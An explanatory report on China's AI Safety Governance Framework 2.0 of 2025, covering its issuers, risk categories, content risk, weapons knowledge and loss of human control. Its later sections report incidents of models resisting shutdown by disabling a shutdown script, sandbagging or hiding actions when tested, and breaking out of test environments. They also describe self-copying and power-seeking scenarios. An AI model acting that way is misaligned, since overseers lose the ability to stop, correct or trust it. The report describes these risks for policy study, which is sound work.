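# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025: the risks it lists, its treatment of jailbreaking, and the global expansion of Chinese AI

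## Who issued the framework and what kind of document it is

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It lists nearly thirty risks, including false output, deepfakes and the loss of human control over AI systems, and pairs them with countermeasures. Two technical bodies published it on 15 September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025), in the newspaper China Daily, reported the launch at that year's Cybersecurity Week in Kunming. Version 1.0 dates from September 2024, and version 3.0 was released on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

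Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, class it as nonregulatory guidance that could inform later standards and rules. Its passage on terrorists who might learn to make weapons with the help of AI, for example, shows that Chinese officials and specialists think this risk is worth worrying about, but it does not require developers to test for it.

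### The regulator, the emergency centre and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It issues binding rules, including those on generative AI. It guided the work on Framework 2.0, but others drafted it.

CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre, led that drafting. Many countries have such centres, which collect reports of attacks and software flaws, warn network operators and coordinate the response to incidents.

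National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards, gave the framework its formal standing. The CAC's announcement, printed in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee. This explains why accounts of the launch differ. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, names only TC260 as the publisher, while Sheehan and Singer credit both TC260 and CNCERT/CC.

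TC260 is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, the state body for national standards and one of the two issuers of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless place TC260 under the CAC, and the framework's history supports them, since the CAC helped guide every version. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, goes further, arguing that the CAC has held back from new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and maintains its influence through TC260 and the framework's yearly updates.

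Many others contributed besides these three bodies. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgments list the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading research laboratories, universities and companies. The two companies they name are Alibaba, which develops some of China's most widely used AI models, and Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips. Firms to which the guidance applies therefore helped to write it. This is normal in standards work and makes the countermeasures more likely to be practicable, but it also gives companies a chance to keep out the measures that would cost them most. The acknowledgments don't show how large either effect was.

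### Guidance that can harden into rules

Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary. They think China's system will probably turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The one precedent is version 1.0, which came out in September 2024. By January 2025, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards that would put it into practice, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. One case is thin evidence for a general rule, but it shows that the framework can lead to regulation.

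Guidance can also influence companies before it becomes a standard. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against when supervising them, though it is not compulsory law. He added that companies that follow it voluntarily gain credibility with customers. Wen is an academic and was not announcing policy, but his description applies equally well to version 2.0, which had the same legal status. It suggests why a Chinese developer might study the framework even though it isn't binding.

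### One Chinese word for safety and security

The official text of Framework 2.0 includes an English translation after the Chinese. The translators had to translate *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers mostly use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against thieves, spies, hackers and hostile states. In Chinese, only the context shows which sense the writer means.

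The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security". On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is translated as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. China Daily (2024) called version 1.0 a framework on "artificial intelligence security". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words. A group of Chinese institutes that issued voluntary industry commitments in July 2025 also used both, translating the single *anquan* in their title as "Security and Safety", as the bilingual text on the Chinese site Secrss shows.

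The English title of the framework is therefore narrower than the Chinese one. Among English-speaking researchers, "AI safety" often means preventing advanced systems from causing serious harm, above all by escaping human control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists foreign export restrictions on chips and threats to "ideological security" among its risks. Both fall under *anquan* but not under "AI safety" in this English sense. Translating the title with "security" alone would wrongly suggest a document about national defence, because the same list includes biased training data, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and AI that seizes control from people.

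### Version 1.0 of September 2024

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, during that year's Cybersecurity Week. The document lists 26 risks in two groups, those inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models and data, and those that arise when people apply it. Most are familiar problems with software and online content. The last entry, under "ethical risks", is uncontrollable AI, which the document treats as a future concern. It then sets out technical countermeasures in the same order as the risks, followed by measures for government and industry, and separate advice for developers, service providers, users in key areas and the general public.

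Version 1.0, published in 2024, mentions changes to employment and the social order under application risks. It has no separate third group for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. SESEC correctly treats that group as an addition of 2025, while Geopolitechs mistakenly attributes it to version 1.0.

Geopolitechs also calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". The 2025 advice is far more detailed, but the contrast understates how concrete version 1.0 was. Version 1.0 already included an instruction to developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. The list of risks grew only slightly, from 26 entries to nearly 30. The drafters made bigger changes to the detail under each heading and to the arrangement of the document.

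### Why an update after one year

According to the preface to Framework 2.0, AI had advanced more than expected in the year since version 1.0, with the arrival of powerful reasoning models and of efficient, lightweight models that anyone can download. Jiang (2025) reported both developments for China Daily in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow any stretch of text. By repeating this step, it can write an answer, a letter or a piece of software. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often many billions, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusting the weights until its predictions fit that text well. In further rounds of training, they reward useful answers and discourage bad ones, which turns the text predictor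 into an assistant that follows instructions. What the model has learned about chemistry or computer networks is spread across the weights, so nobody can simply look up a dangerous fact and delete it.

Reasoning models are trained further with rewards for correct results on hard problems, such as those in mathematics or programming. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. This made them much better at specialised work. The same ability can help a chemist or someone who wants to misuse chemistry, so a stronger model can do more harm if its protections fail.

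Those protections are called safeguards. Some are in the model's weights, because developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that check what users type and what the model produces, and monitoring that lets a company spot and block an abusive customer. As long as the model runs only on the company's own servers, all of these safeguards work together, and the company can fix a weakness for every user at once.

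The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. The framework calls such models "open-source", although developers often don't release the training data. Anyone can run a copy on their own machines, where the developer's filters and monitoring don't apply, and can train it further, which may make it refuse less often. TC260 says in version 3.0 that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of an open model, and that nobody can repair all the copies centrally. The committee also criticizes closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to check. "Lightweight" models are small and efficient enough to run on cheap hardware, so many more people can use and alter them.

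R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, combined both developments. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) includes the release as part of its background. Version 1.0 of the framework was four months old when R1 was released, and its drafters had considered the reuse of models mainly as a way for security flaws to pass from one product to the next. Geopolitechs adds two more changes from the same year: language models developed into agents that carry out tasks by themselves, and work on connecting brains to computers progressed.

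### How the document is laid out

Framework 2.0 opens with principles of governance, which in version 1.0 ranged from tolerance towards innovation to international cooperation. It then classifies risks, now in three groups (inherent, application and derivative), and sets out technical measures for particular risks. Sheehan and Singer regard this pairing of risks and measures as the core of the document. It makes the framework fairly easy to check, since a reader can look up what the drafters propose for any listed risk, though the proposal is sometimes a single vague sentence.

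The part on governance measures covers what government, industry and the public can do, including legislation, ethics reviews, shared risk databases and a national system for assessing AI safety. Sheehan and Singer highlight the assessment system and caution that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature, in China as elsewhere.

The safety guidelines changed the most in form. Version 1.0 gave advice to four audiences, while Framework 2.0 organizes its advice by the stages of an AI system's life cycle, from research and development through deployment and operation to everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in this part. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, deployers should check third-party tools for weaknesses, and operators should keep logs. According to SESEC, advice organized by product stage leaves fewer gaps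 than advice for separate groups. But a company that builds, deploys and runs its own system now has to gather its duties from several places.

Framework 2.0 also contains a five-level scheme for grading the risk of AI applications and a new appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. The first principle is human control, meaning that people should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system.

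## How the framework classifies AI risks

Framework 2.0 sorts AI risks into three categories. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model that invents facts or training data full of errors. Application risks arise when people use AI carelessly, for a job it can't do, or to commit a crime. Derivative risks are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as falling demand for labour.

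TC260 kept the three categories in version 3.0 and explained why it divides the risks this way. AI is a product of information technology, so its models, data and computing facilities inevitably have defects. It is also a tool for raising productivity, which people can misuse. Because it imitates and extends human intelligence, it can affect social structures, the natural environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control.

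The English names for the risk categories vary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper on the risks of the most advanced models, calls inherent risks "endogenous". The English table of contents of version 3.0 uses "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another for the same Chinese word, *yansheng* (衍生).

The framework's three categories classify risks by different criteria. "Inherent" refers to the cause of a harm, "application" to the situation in which it happens, and "derivative" to how far its effects reach. A single event can therefore belong to several categories.

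Other frameworks classify AI risks differently. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the International AI Safety Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This separates deliberate harm from accidents, whereas the Chinese application category includes both a fraudster's fake video and a power company's faulty software. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is built around four activities (govern, map, measure and manage), and some AI companies classify risks by what their models can do. Framework 2.0 is closer to a catalogue, which suits a document that pairs each harm with a remedy but is less useful for judging how dangerous a particular model is.

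### The named risks

Framework 2.0 builds on the 26 risks in version 1.0. The table shows these in their original order, with the names slightly shortened.

| Group in version 1.0 | Named risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | Explainability | Nobody can trace how a model reached its output, so errors are hard to correct and blame is hard to assign. |
| | Bias and discrimination | Designers' preferences or poor data lead to unfair output, for example about ethnicity, religion or region. |
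| | Robustness | A system performs worse when conditions change or someone interferes with it. |
| | Stealing and tampering | Attackers copy or alter a model's parameters, or plant a hidden trigger (a backdoor). |
| | Unreliable output | A model presents false or unreasonable content as fact. |
| | Adversarial attack | Attackers design inputs that push a model into errors. |
| Inherent: data | Illegal collection and use of data | Companies gather data without consent or use personal information improperly. |
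| | Improper content and poisoning | Training data contain illegal or false material, or attackers corrupt them on purpose. |
| | Unregulated annotation | Staff label training examples wrongly, and the model learns their mistakes. |
| | Data leakage | Personal or confidential data escape through poor handling, attacks or deceptive prompts. |
| Inherent: AI systems | Defects and backdoors | The software tools for building AI contain weaknesses that attackers can exploit. |
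| | Computing infrastructure | Attackers waste computing power, or a security problem spreads between connected facilities. |
| | Supply chain | Foreign export restrictions cut off chips, software or tools. |
| Application: cyberspace | Information and content safety | Output contains false, discriminatory or illegal material, or threatens "ideological security". |
| | Confusing facts and bypassing authentication | Unlabelled AI content deceives people, and synthetic faces or voices defeat identity checks. |
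| | Leakage through improper use | Employees enter internal information into an AI service. |
| | Abuse for cyberattacks | Attackers use AI to find weaknesses, crack passwords or write malicious code. |
| | Flaws passed on through model reuse | A flaw in a general-purpose model reaches the products that others build on it. |
| Application: real world | Traditional economic and social security | Errors or breakdowns in finance, energy, transport or medicine endanger people and property. |
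| | Illegal and criminal activities | Criminals use AI to learn techniques, hide what they do or make tools. |
| | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Knowledge with both civilian and military uses helps non-experts to make weapons. |
| Application: cognitive | Information cocoons | Personalised services narrow what people see. |
| | Cognitive warfare | Fake news and automated accounts influence what a population believes. |
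| Application: ethical | Discrimination and the intelligence divide | Systems sort people into groups and treat them unequally, and some regions fall behind in AI. |
| | Challenge to the traditional social order | AI changes industries and people's views on employment, fertility and education. |
| | Uncontrollable AI in the future | AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. |

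Many of these risks predate modern AI. Data leakage and software backdoors are ordinary concerns for a cybersecurity committee, and the supply chain entry is about trade policy. The two "cognitive" risks concern what people read and come to believe, not how machines reason.

Accounts of Framework 2.0 mention many of the same risks. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, mentions bias, robustness, adversarial attacks, poisoned data, privacy leaks, crime and weapons. Lin's four headings (technical, data, application and societal) are a journalist's summary and don't match the official categories. For example, Lin puts weapons under "societal", while Jiang reports them among the framework's real-world threats.

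### What changed after version 1.0

The derivative category was new in 2025. In the principles of version 1.0, TC260 had promised to identify risks from "two perspectives", the technology and its application.

The newsletter Geopolitechs credits version 1.0 with a third category, derivative risks, but it seems to have described the 2025 list under the old version's name. Its examples include the electricity use of data centres and students who lose their creativity because they rely on AI too much. Both match the 2025 list, and neither is among the 26 entries of 2024.

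If so, its other examples are also evidence about Framework 2.0. Geopolitechs gives flaws in chips and software as examples of application risks, and Lin also places software vulnerabilities under application security. Version 1.0 classified such flaws as inherent risks, so the drafters probably moved them in 2025. Version 3.0 classifies them as inherent risks again, in a group on computing facilities and operating environments. Both placements are defensible, since a faulty chip is a defect in the technology but causes harm in a running system.

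The third category is easier to reconstruct because several accounts agree. It contains the three ethical risks from version 1.0, described in more detail, and about five new ones.

| Derivative risk in Framework 2.0 | Nearest match in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Labour and employment | A few words on views of employment, under social order |
| Electricity, land and water | None |
| Amplified bias | Discrimination and the intelligence divide |
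| Education and innovation | A few words on views of education, under social order |
| Research ethics | None |
| Dependence on human-like AI | None |
| Social order | Challenge to the traditional social order |
| Loss of human control | Uncontrollable AI in the future |

Adding five new entries to the original 26 would make 31, but Sheehan and Singer count "nearly thirty" in Framework 2.0, so the drafters probably also merged or dropped a few older entries.

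Framework 2.0 also rewrites some entries from the earlier version. The entry on dual-use technologies is now longer and covers the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The entry on flaws that spread through reused models now discusses open-source models and the criminals who might retrain them.

### The derivative risks in detail

The framework makes its most sweeping claim about labour. In Jiang's translation, AI is speeding up changes in the "forces and relations of production", Marxist terms for the tools and skills people use to produce things and the arrangements of ownership and work around them. The framework argues that as capital, technology and data become more important, labour loses value and demand for "traditional labor" falls markedly. Sheehan and Singer quote a slightly different translation with the same content. Both versions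 use the present tense, describing the decline as already under way. Neither quotation includes figures or specifies which jobs are at risk.

The Chinese term *anquan* can cover social stability, so it fits a fall in demand for workers, which English speakers would not usually call a safety problem. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, listed social stability among the things the framework should protect, alongside national security and the long-term survival of humanity, in a commentary on the CAC's website that Jiang cites. Sheehan and Singer point out that the government's AI+ Plan calls for AI throughout the economy, but wide adoption would also reduce the demand for workers.

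The framework attributes growing use of electricity, land and water to the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure". This wording implies that the problem is poor planning rather than computing itself, so a better-planned programme of data centres could be just as large. The passage also mentions China's aim of green, low-carbon development, which gives energy and environment officials a reason to pay attention to a document by cybersecurity specialists.

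The education entry concerns people who rely on AI tools and lose their capacity for "independent learning, research, and creative" work, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. SESEC summarises it as a threat to both education and innovation. The concern therefore covers researchers as well as pupils, because a country that wants to invent new technology needs researchers who can think without AI. Elsewhere, Framework 2.0 advises users against overusing AI, according to Geopolitechs.

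The entry on research ethics is narrower. Sheehan and Singer report that it covers sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, where AI makes biological information available to more people. Someone without the training or supervision of a professional laboratory could then attempt work that an ethics committee would normally review first. This entry is close to the one on weapons, since knowledge of the same organism could serve either purpose, but research can be unethical even if the researcher never intends to hurt anyone.

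Another new entry covers what the official English text calls "anthropomorphic interaction", meaning products that behave like a person, such as companion chatbots. Users may become emotionally dependent on these products, which then influences how they behave. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American think tank where Sheehan and Singer work, traces the entry to events abroad. Chinese policy discussions often cite a lawsuit against the company Character.ai, since settled, which alleged that one of its chatbot characters had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. China had no comparably famous case, so the standards committee listed this risk without a domestic scandal prompting it.

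The entry on social order has changed least. In both versions, the risk is that AI will transform industry and upset traditional views on employment, having children and education. TC260 did not explain in 2024 how AI would change views on having children, and the 2025 passage that Jiang quotes does not explain it either. It is hard to see how anyone could test for this risk or tell whether a countermeasure had worked.

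Most derivative risks share that difficulty to some degree. A developer can measure how often its model invents facts, but no single company can measure or reverse a national fall in demand for labour. Version 1.0's technical measures against ethical risks included filtering training data and checking outputs, which can reduce bias but does not help workers who have lost their jobs. Ministries and schools would have to do most of the work on the new entries, but the framework does not require them to act.

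### Three cases on the boundary

A single incident can fall under both an inherent risk and an application risk. Suppose a doctor asks an AI system about a drug, receives a false answer and harms a patient. The false answer is an inherent risk, called "unreliable output" in version 1.0. The injury falls under an application risk in the same document that covers AI in diagnosis and treatment and lists hallucinations as a cause of harm.

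The two entries lead to different remedies. If the problem is the model, the developer should use more accurate training data and make the system's reasoning easier to follow. If it is the application, the hospital and its supplier should restrict the system to suitable tasks and switch off functions that could cause trouble. A hospital that regarded hallucination purely as a model flaw might wait for the developer to fix it. That would be unwise because, as TC260 says in version 3.0, a model makes decisions by statistics and can't be completely reliable. Some errors will always reach the doctor, so somebody has to check the system's output. Doctors who consult the system every day could also gradually lose the ability to diagnose without it, which would be a derivative risk.

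Fraud that uses a deepfake (a realistic synthetic image, recording or video) is more clearly an application risk. A model that produces a convincing copy of a voice is working properly, and a better model would make the fraud easier. Several entries could still apply. If the fraudster fools a bank's voice recognition, the case belongs with "bypassing authentication". If he phones an elderly woman and pretends to be her grandson, it looks more like ordinary crime with a new tool. The false recording is also a matter of content safety, which in version 1.0 includes threats to people's property.

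Labels on AI-generated content are one remedy for deception, though fraudsters have reason to remove them. Another is detection, and according to Jiang, Framework 2.0 recommends tools for detecting deepfakes in settings such as government announcements and the collection of evidence for courts. Officials can install software and train staff in these settings, which is much harder to do for private telephone calls. The remedies also don't always match the risks they are listed under. Version 1.0 puts the advice to label AI output among the measures for *inherent* risks, although deceiving people with unlabelled content is an application risk.

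Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the hardest of the three to classify. Framework 2.0 treats it as a derivative risk, which is defensible because the chatbot works properly, the user isn't misusing it, and the harm may build up over months and spread to family life or society at large. But the dependence begins with one person using one product, and the company decides how affectionate that product is, so it could also be classed as an application risk or even a design flaw. TC260 seems to have moved partly towards this view. Version 3.0 lists emotional dependence on care and companion robots under application risks, in a group on AI with a physical body.

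Regulators have acted on risks that the framework classes as derivative. By February 2026 China had draft rules on human-like AI services, which the Carnegie Endowment connects to the concerns in Framework 2.0, and final interim rules followed. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* compares the two texts. Much of the draft concerned how a company should respond to a user who shows signs of self-harm or dependence. The final rules concentrate on risky services and functions, and link training data, ethics review and security assessments. Regulators thus shifted their focus from responses to individual users towards product design, where a developer has the most control.

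A risk's category mainly affects where readers look for advice and who seems responsible. Developers seem responsible for inherent risks, developers and deployers for application risks, and often the state for derivative risks. The category has no direct legal consequence because the framework is voluntary. Readers who consult only one category can still miss important advice. A hospital that studied the application risks but skipped the inherent ones, for example, would miss much of what it needs to know about false answers.

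### Information content risk

Information content risk is the danger that AI will produce material that is illegal or politically unacceptable in China, or otherwise harmful. Version 1.0 lists it first among the application risks, under the name "information and content safety". The entry includes false information, discrimination, leaks of private data, infringement of other people's rights, and threats to national security and to "ideological security", which usually refers to protecting the Communist Party's official ideology from competing ideas. It also covers cases where users enter harmful requests and get harmful answers because the system lacks adequate protection.

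This risk does not depend on whether the output is true. If a chatbot gives the wrong height for a mountain, its output is unreliable, but censors would not object. Its developer may be in serious trouble, however, if it accurately describes a forbidden episode in Chinese history. Making models more accurate therefore doesn't remove the risk and may occasionally increase it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, counts more than 30 named safety risks in a 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI. Several would be familiar in any country, such as biased algorithms, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement. But the standard also has guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, which CSET describes as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

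The framework also addresses content risks outside the entry devoted to them. Version 1.0 lists illegal and extreme material in training data as an inherent risk because the model might reproduce it. Cognitive warfare, which aims to influence a whole population, is a separate application risk. In version 3.0, TC260 mentions illegal output again when it describes unsuitable training data and attacks that get around a model's protections. Only one of the nearly thirty entries is devoted to content, so counting entries understates how much of the framework deals with it.

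### Which risks come first

The list groups risks by category and doesn't rank them, so a risk near the end isn't necessarily minor. The last entry in version 1.0, for example, is AI that seizes control from humanity. Framework 2.0 has five risk levels, but they apply to particular uses of AI rather than to the entries on the list.

Sheehan and Singer argue that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address data privacy, discrimination and effects on labour. They don't expect this to change, but they see the new material on open-source models, weapons and loss of control as an attempt to consider large-scale dangers before they arise.

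Wang, a Chinese commentator, says the framework's aim has shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, which he calls a "major leap". He also says the new section goes beyond familiar topics such as harmful content. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, regards the attention to extreme risks as one of the most important updates.

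These views conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Hong were explaining what was new in a document, and content control was not new, while Sheehan and Singer were describing the law. The law is the better guide for a company deciding what to do this year, because a regulator can punish the company for a forbidden answer but not for ignoring voluntary guidance on electricity use.

The rules on human-like AI came after Sheehan and Singer wrote, so they are a useful test of the argument. Emotional dependence is mainly a social and psychological harm, and it went from a new entry in the framework to binding rules fairly quickly. That suggests other concerns can produce regulation too. But the evidence is mixed, because the final text also covers content safety. The introduction to an interview published by Fudan University also cites information security as a reason for the rules, and in the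 interview a CAC official lists national security among their aims. A binding rule on job losses or the water use of data centres would be a clearer test, because it would have little to do with what a chatbot may say.

The order of risks in version 3.0 suggests some change in emphasis since 2025. The application risks now begin with agents, followed by robots and cyberattacks, whereas in 2024 they began with content. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that agents and robots deserved separate treatment because what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. In its principles, TC260 also singles out loss of control over agents as a prominent risk, which is the closest it comes to naming a priority.

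Even a formal requirement is an imperfect sign of what officials will insist on. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a translation of the national standard that took effect in November 2025. Its translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures in an industry where competition is fierce and new models appear frequently.

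## Weapons knowledge and loss of human control

Framework 2.0 covers two dangers that could kill people on a very large scale: terrorists using AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and people losing control of AI itself. Both were already in version 1.0, but the 2025 version explains the weapons risk more fully and gives human control a much more prominent place.

### How a model could spread weapons knowledge

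The weapons entry concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, loss of control means knowledge spreading beyond the governments and laboratories that guard it, rather than people losing control of AI. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use such weapons, but did not explain how.

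The explanation that Jiang quotes from Framework 2.0 starts with training data, a broad collection of text that may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the web or a set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. The model can then use facts that were not in its training data.

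A model with search is more useful to a terrorist than a search engine or a model alone, because it can find a technical paper and explain it to him. A search engine can find a paper that he doesn't understand, while a model without search may be able to explain the subject but lack the details.

Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training "inevitably incorporates dual-use knowledge". In Jiang's more cautious translation, the datasets only "may include" such knowledge. Sheehan and Singer's reading is still reasonable, because a model can hardly learn chemistry or biology without learning some facts that are also useful for weapons.

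*非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reviews the evidence that models can give this kind of help. In it, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian describes how OpenAI and academic experts tested a model on toxic chemicals. Without safeguards, the model helped non-specialists understand complex chemical processes faster than ordinary search did, even though it had no secret data and nobody asked it to invent a weapon. It could not carry out a synthesis or check whether one had worked.

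Xiao also cites a December 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers questioned three models from 2024 and got fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA that companies sell. All the models in these tests were American. Newer models are considerably better at science, so the results probably understate what a model can now explain when its safeguards fail. Even with instructions, a terrorist would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Xiao says there is broad international agreement that such attacks are fairly unlikely but would have extremely severe consequences.

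### Excluding sensitive data from training

Framework 2.0 lists excluding sensitive data on these weapons from training as one of its countermeasures. The wording Sheehan and Singer quote is almost identical to that of version 1.0, so the drafters expanded their account of the risk but kept this remedy.

Excluding dangerous documents from the training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses to explain a dangerous process may still have the knowledge in its weights. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that deceptive prompts or attacks can extract sensitive information from the weights. A model can't recite a document it never processed, whatever the prompt. The method should therefore work best on rare, specialised documents, such as detailed laboratory procedures for handling a dangerous virus. They make up a tiny part of the training data, and few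 ordinary users would miss them. The protection remains when a developer releases the weights, though someone who has the missing documents could train the model on them.

Excluding sensitive data works less well against knowledge that a model can piece together from other material. Xiao argues that the risk comes from combining and explaining scattered information, not from access to sensitive raw data. University chemistry covers much of what a chemical weapons programme builds on, so a developer could not remove that knowledge from a model without also removing the chemistry.

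Developers also have to decide which data are sensitive, a term that version 1.0 leaves undefined. Training datasets are too large for people to read, so software has to do most of the sorting. A loose filter will miss dangerous passages, especially in unusual languages or formats, but tightening it will also remove histories of the atomic bomb, commentary on arms treaties and papers about vaccines.

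A strict filter would particularly hinder scientists who protect people from these weapons. Vaccine developers study how viruses infect cells. Doctors who treat pesticide poisoning need to understand nerve agents, because some pesticides affect the body in the same way. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, summarises an essay by Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University. She warns that models with their safeguards removed could help bioterrorists, but also expects AI to improve early warning of biological threats and emergency decision-making. A model without knowledge of dangerous organisms would be of little use for either.

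A developer could keep this knowledge out of its general models and offer a specialised model to approved laboratories. Xiao Qian similarly recommends restricting the release of models with proven weapons-related abilities and widening access in stages. This would preserve more legitimate research than a strict filter on every model, but somebody would have to check who the users are and what they do with the model.

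Retrieval can undo much of the benefit of excluding weapons knowledge from training data. If a model can search the web, it can find documents that its developer removed. Even without a search tool, users can paste documents in. The model may understand these less well if it lacks the background knowledge, but general scientific knowledge will often be enough. A fair test of exclusion would compare filtered and unfiltered models on the same questions, with and without search. The framework names retrieval as part of the danger, so a measure that covers only training data addresses only part of the risk it describes.

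Other measures deal with retrieval better. In version 1.0's table of risks and remedies, TC260 paired data exclusion with improper training content and data leaks, not with weapons. Against the misuse of weapons knowledge, it recommended removing functions that people might abuse and tracing a system's end users. A company could, for example, block its search tool from certain documents and investigate customers whose questions follow a worrying pattern. These controls work only while the company itself runs the system.

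### The loss-of-control scenario

Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). In the glossary, the term can mean either that a system fails to follow its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that insults customers is out of control in the first sense, but its owner can still turn it off. The extreme scenario in Framework 2.0 concerns the far more serious case in which nobody can turn the system off.

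In the scenario Jiang quotes, AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power, and then compete with humanity for control. The framework says this "cannot be excluded", which is a weaker claim than a forecast and almost impossible to refute. Version 1.0 already included every element except the sudden leap.

Researchers can already test some parts of the scenario. They can give a model a task on an isolated network and record whether it takes computing power or permissions that nobody gave it. They can also test whether it can copy its weights to another machine and start a working copy. A positive result shows that the model has a dangerous ability, but not that it would use it outside the laboratory. Failing to find the behaviour is weaker evidence, because a better prompt or a longer test might have produced it.

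Power-seeking is harder to test because a model may acquire extra permissions just to help with its task. This is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim of gaining power. Researchers would need to find the same behaviour across many unrelated tasks, including some where extra power doesn't help.

There is no accepted test for self-awareness in the sense of conscious experience. Models learn from text written by people, so they can describe feelings whether or not they have any. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, discussed self-awareness and cited a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is weak evidence of consciousness, since programs that aren't conscious can also exchange signals people can't read. The danger doesn't depend on consciousness. Ordinary computer viruses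 copy themselves, and an AI system that did the same could be just as hard to stop whether or not it was self-aware.

Nobody can test a leap in intelligence before it happens. Regular measurements could show whether progress has been gradual so far, but gradual progress doesn't rule out a later jump.

By September 2026, TC260 could cite actual incidents as well as possible risks. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. According to these reports, other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 lists such behaviour among the inherent risks of models, separately from the broader possibility that AI escapes human control.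 None of these incidents meant that people had permanently lost control, but they show that it is unsafe to assume that a model will obey a stop command or behave in tests as it does in use.

### Human control as a principle

Framework 2.0 added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, to the four in version 1.0. According to cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing, its purpose is to keep AI development safe, reliable and controllable, and to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. The 2026 version also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to support the principle.

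The principle combines two goals, trustworthiness and control, and a system can meet one without the other. A model may be very reliable in everyday work and still be hard to stop if something goes wrong, while a simple program that often makes mistakes may be easy to turn off. Companies therefore need to test for each separately.

The appendix on trustworthy AI supports this principle by calling for people to keep final authority at critical stages. According to Jiang, it also covers value alignment, or making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human values.

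A bank employee with final authority over an AI agent might approve every large payment before the agent sends it, supervise the agent and reverse its mistakes afterwards, or merely be able to turn it off. Approval in advance gives people the most control, but it is slow and becomes impractical when an agent takes thousands of small steps. Reversal works for a mistaken booking but not for a patient who has received the wrong drug. A sensible company would therefore reserve advance approval for actions that are hard to undo.

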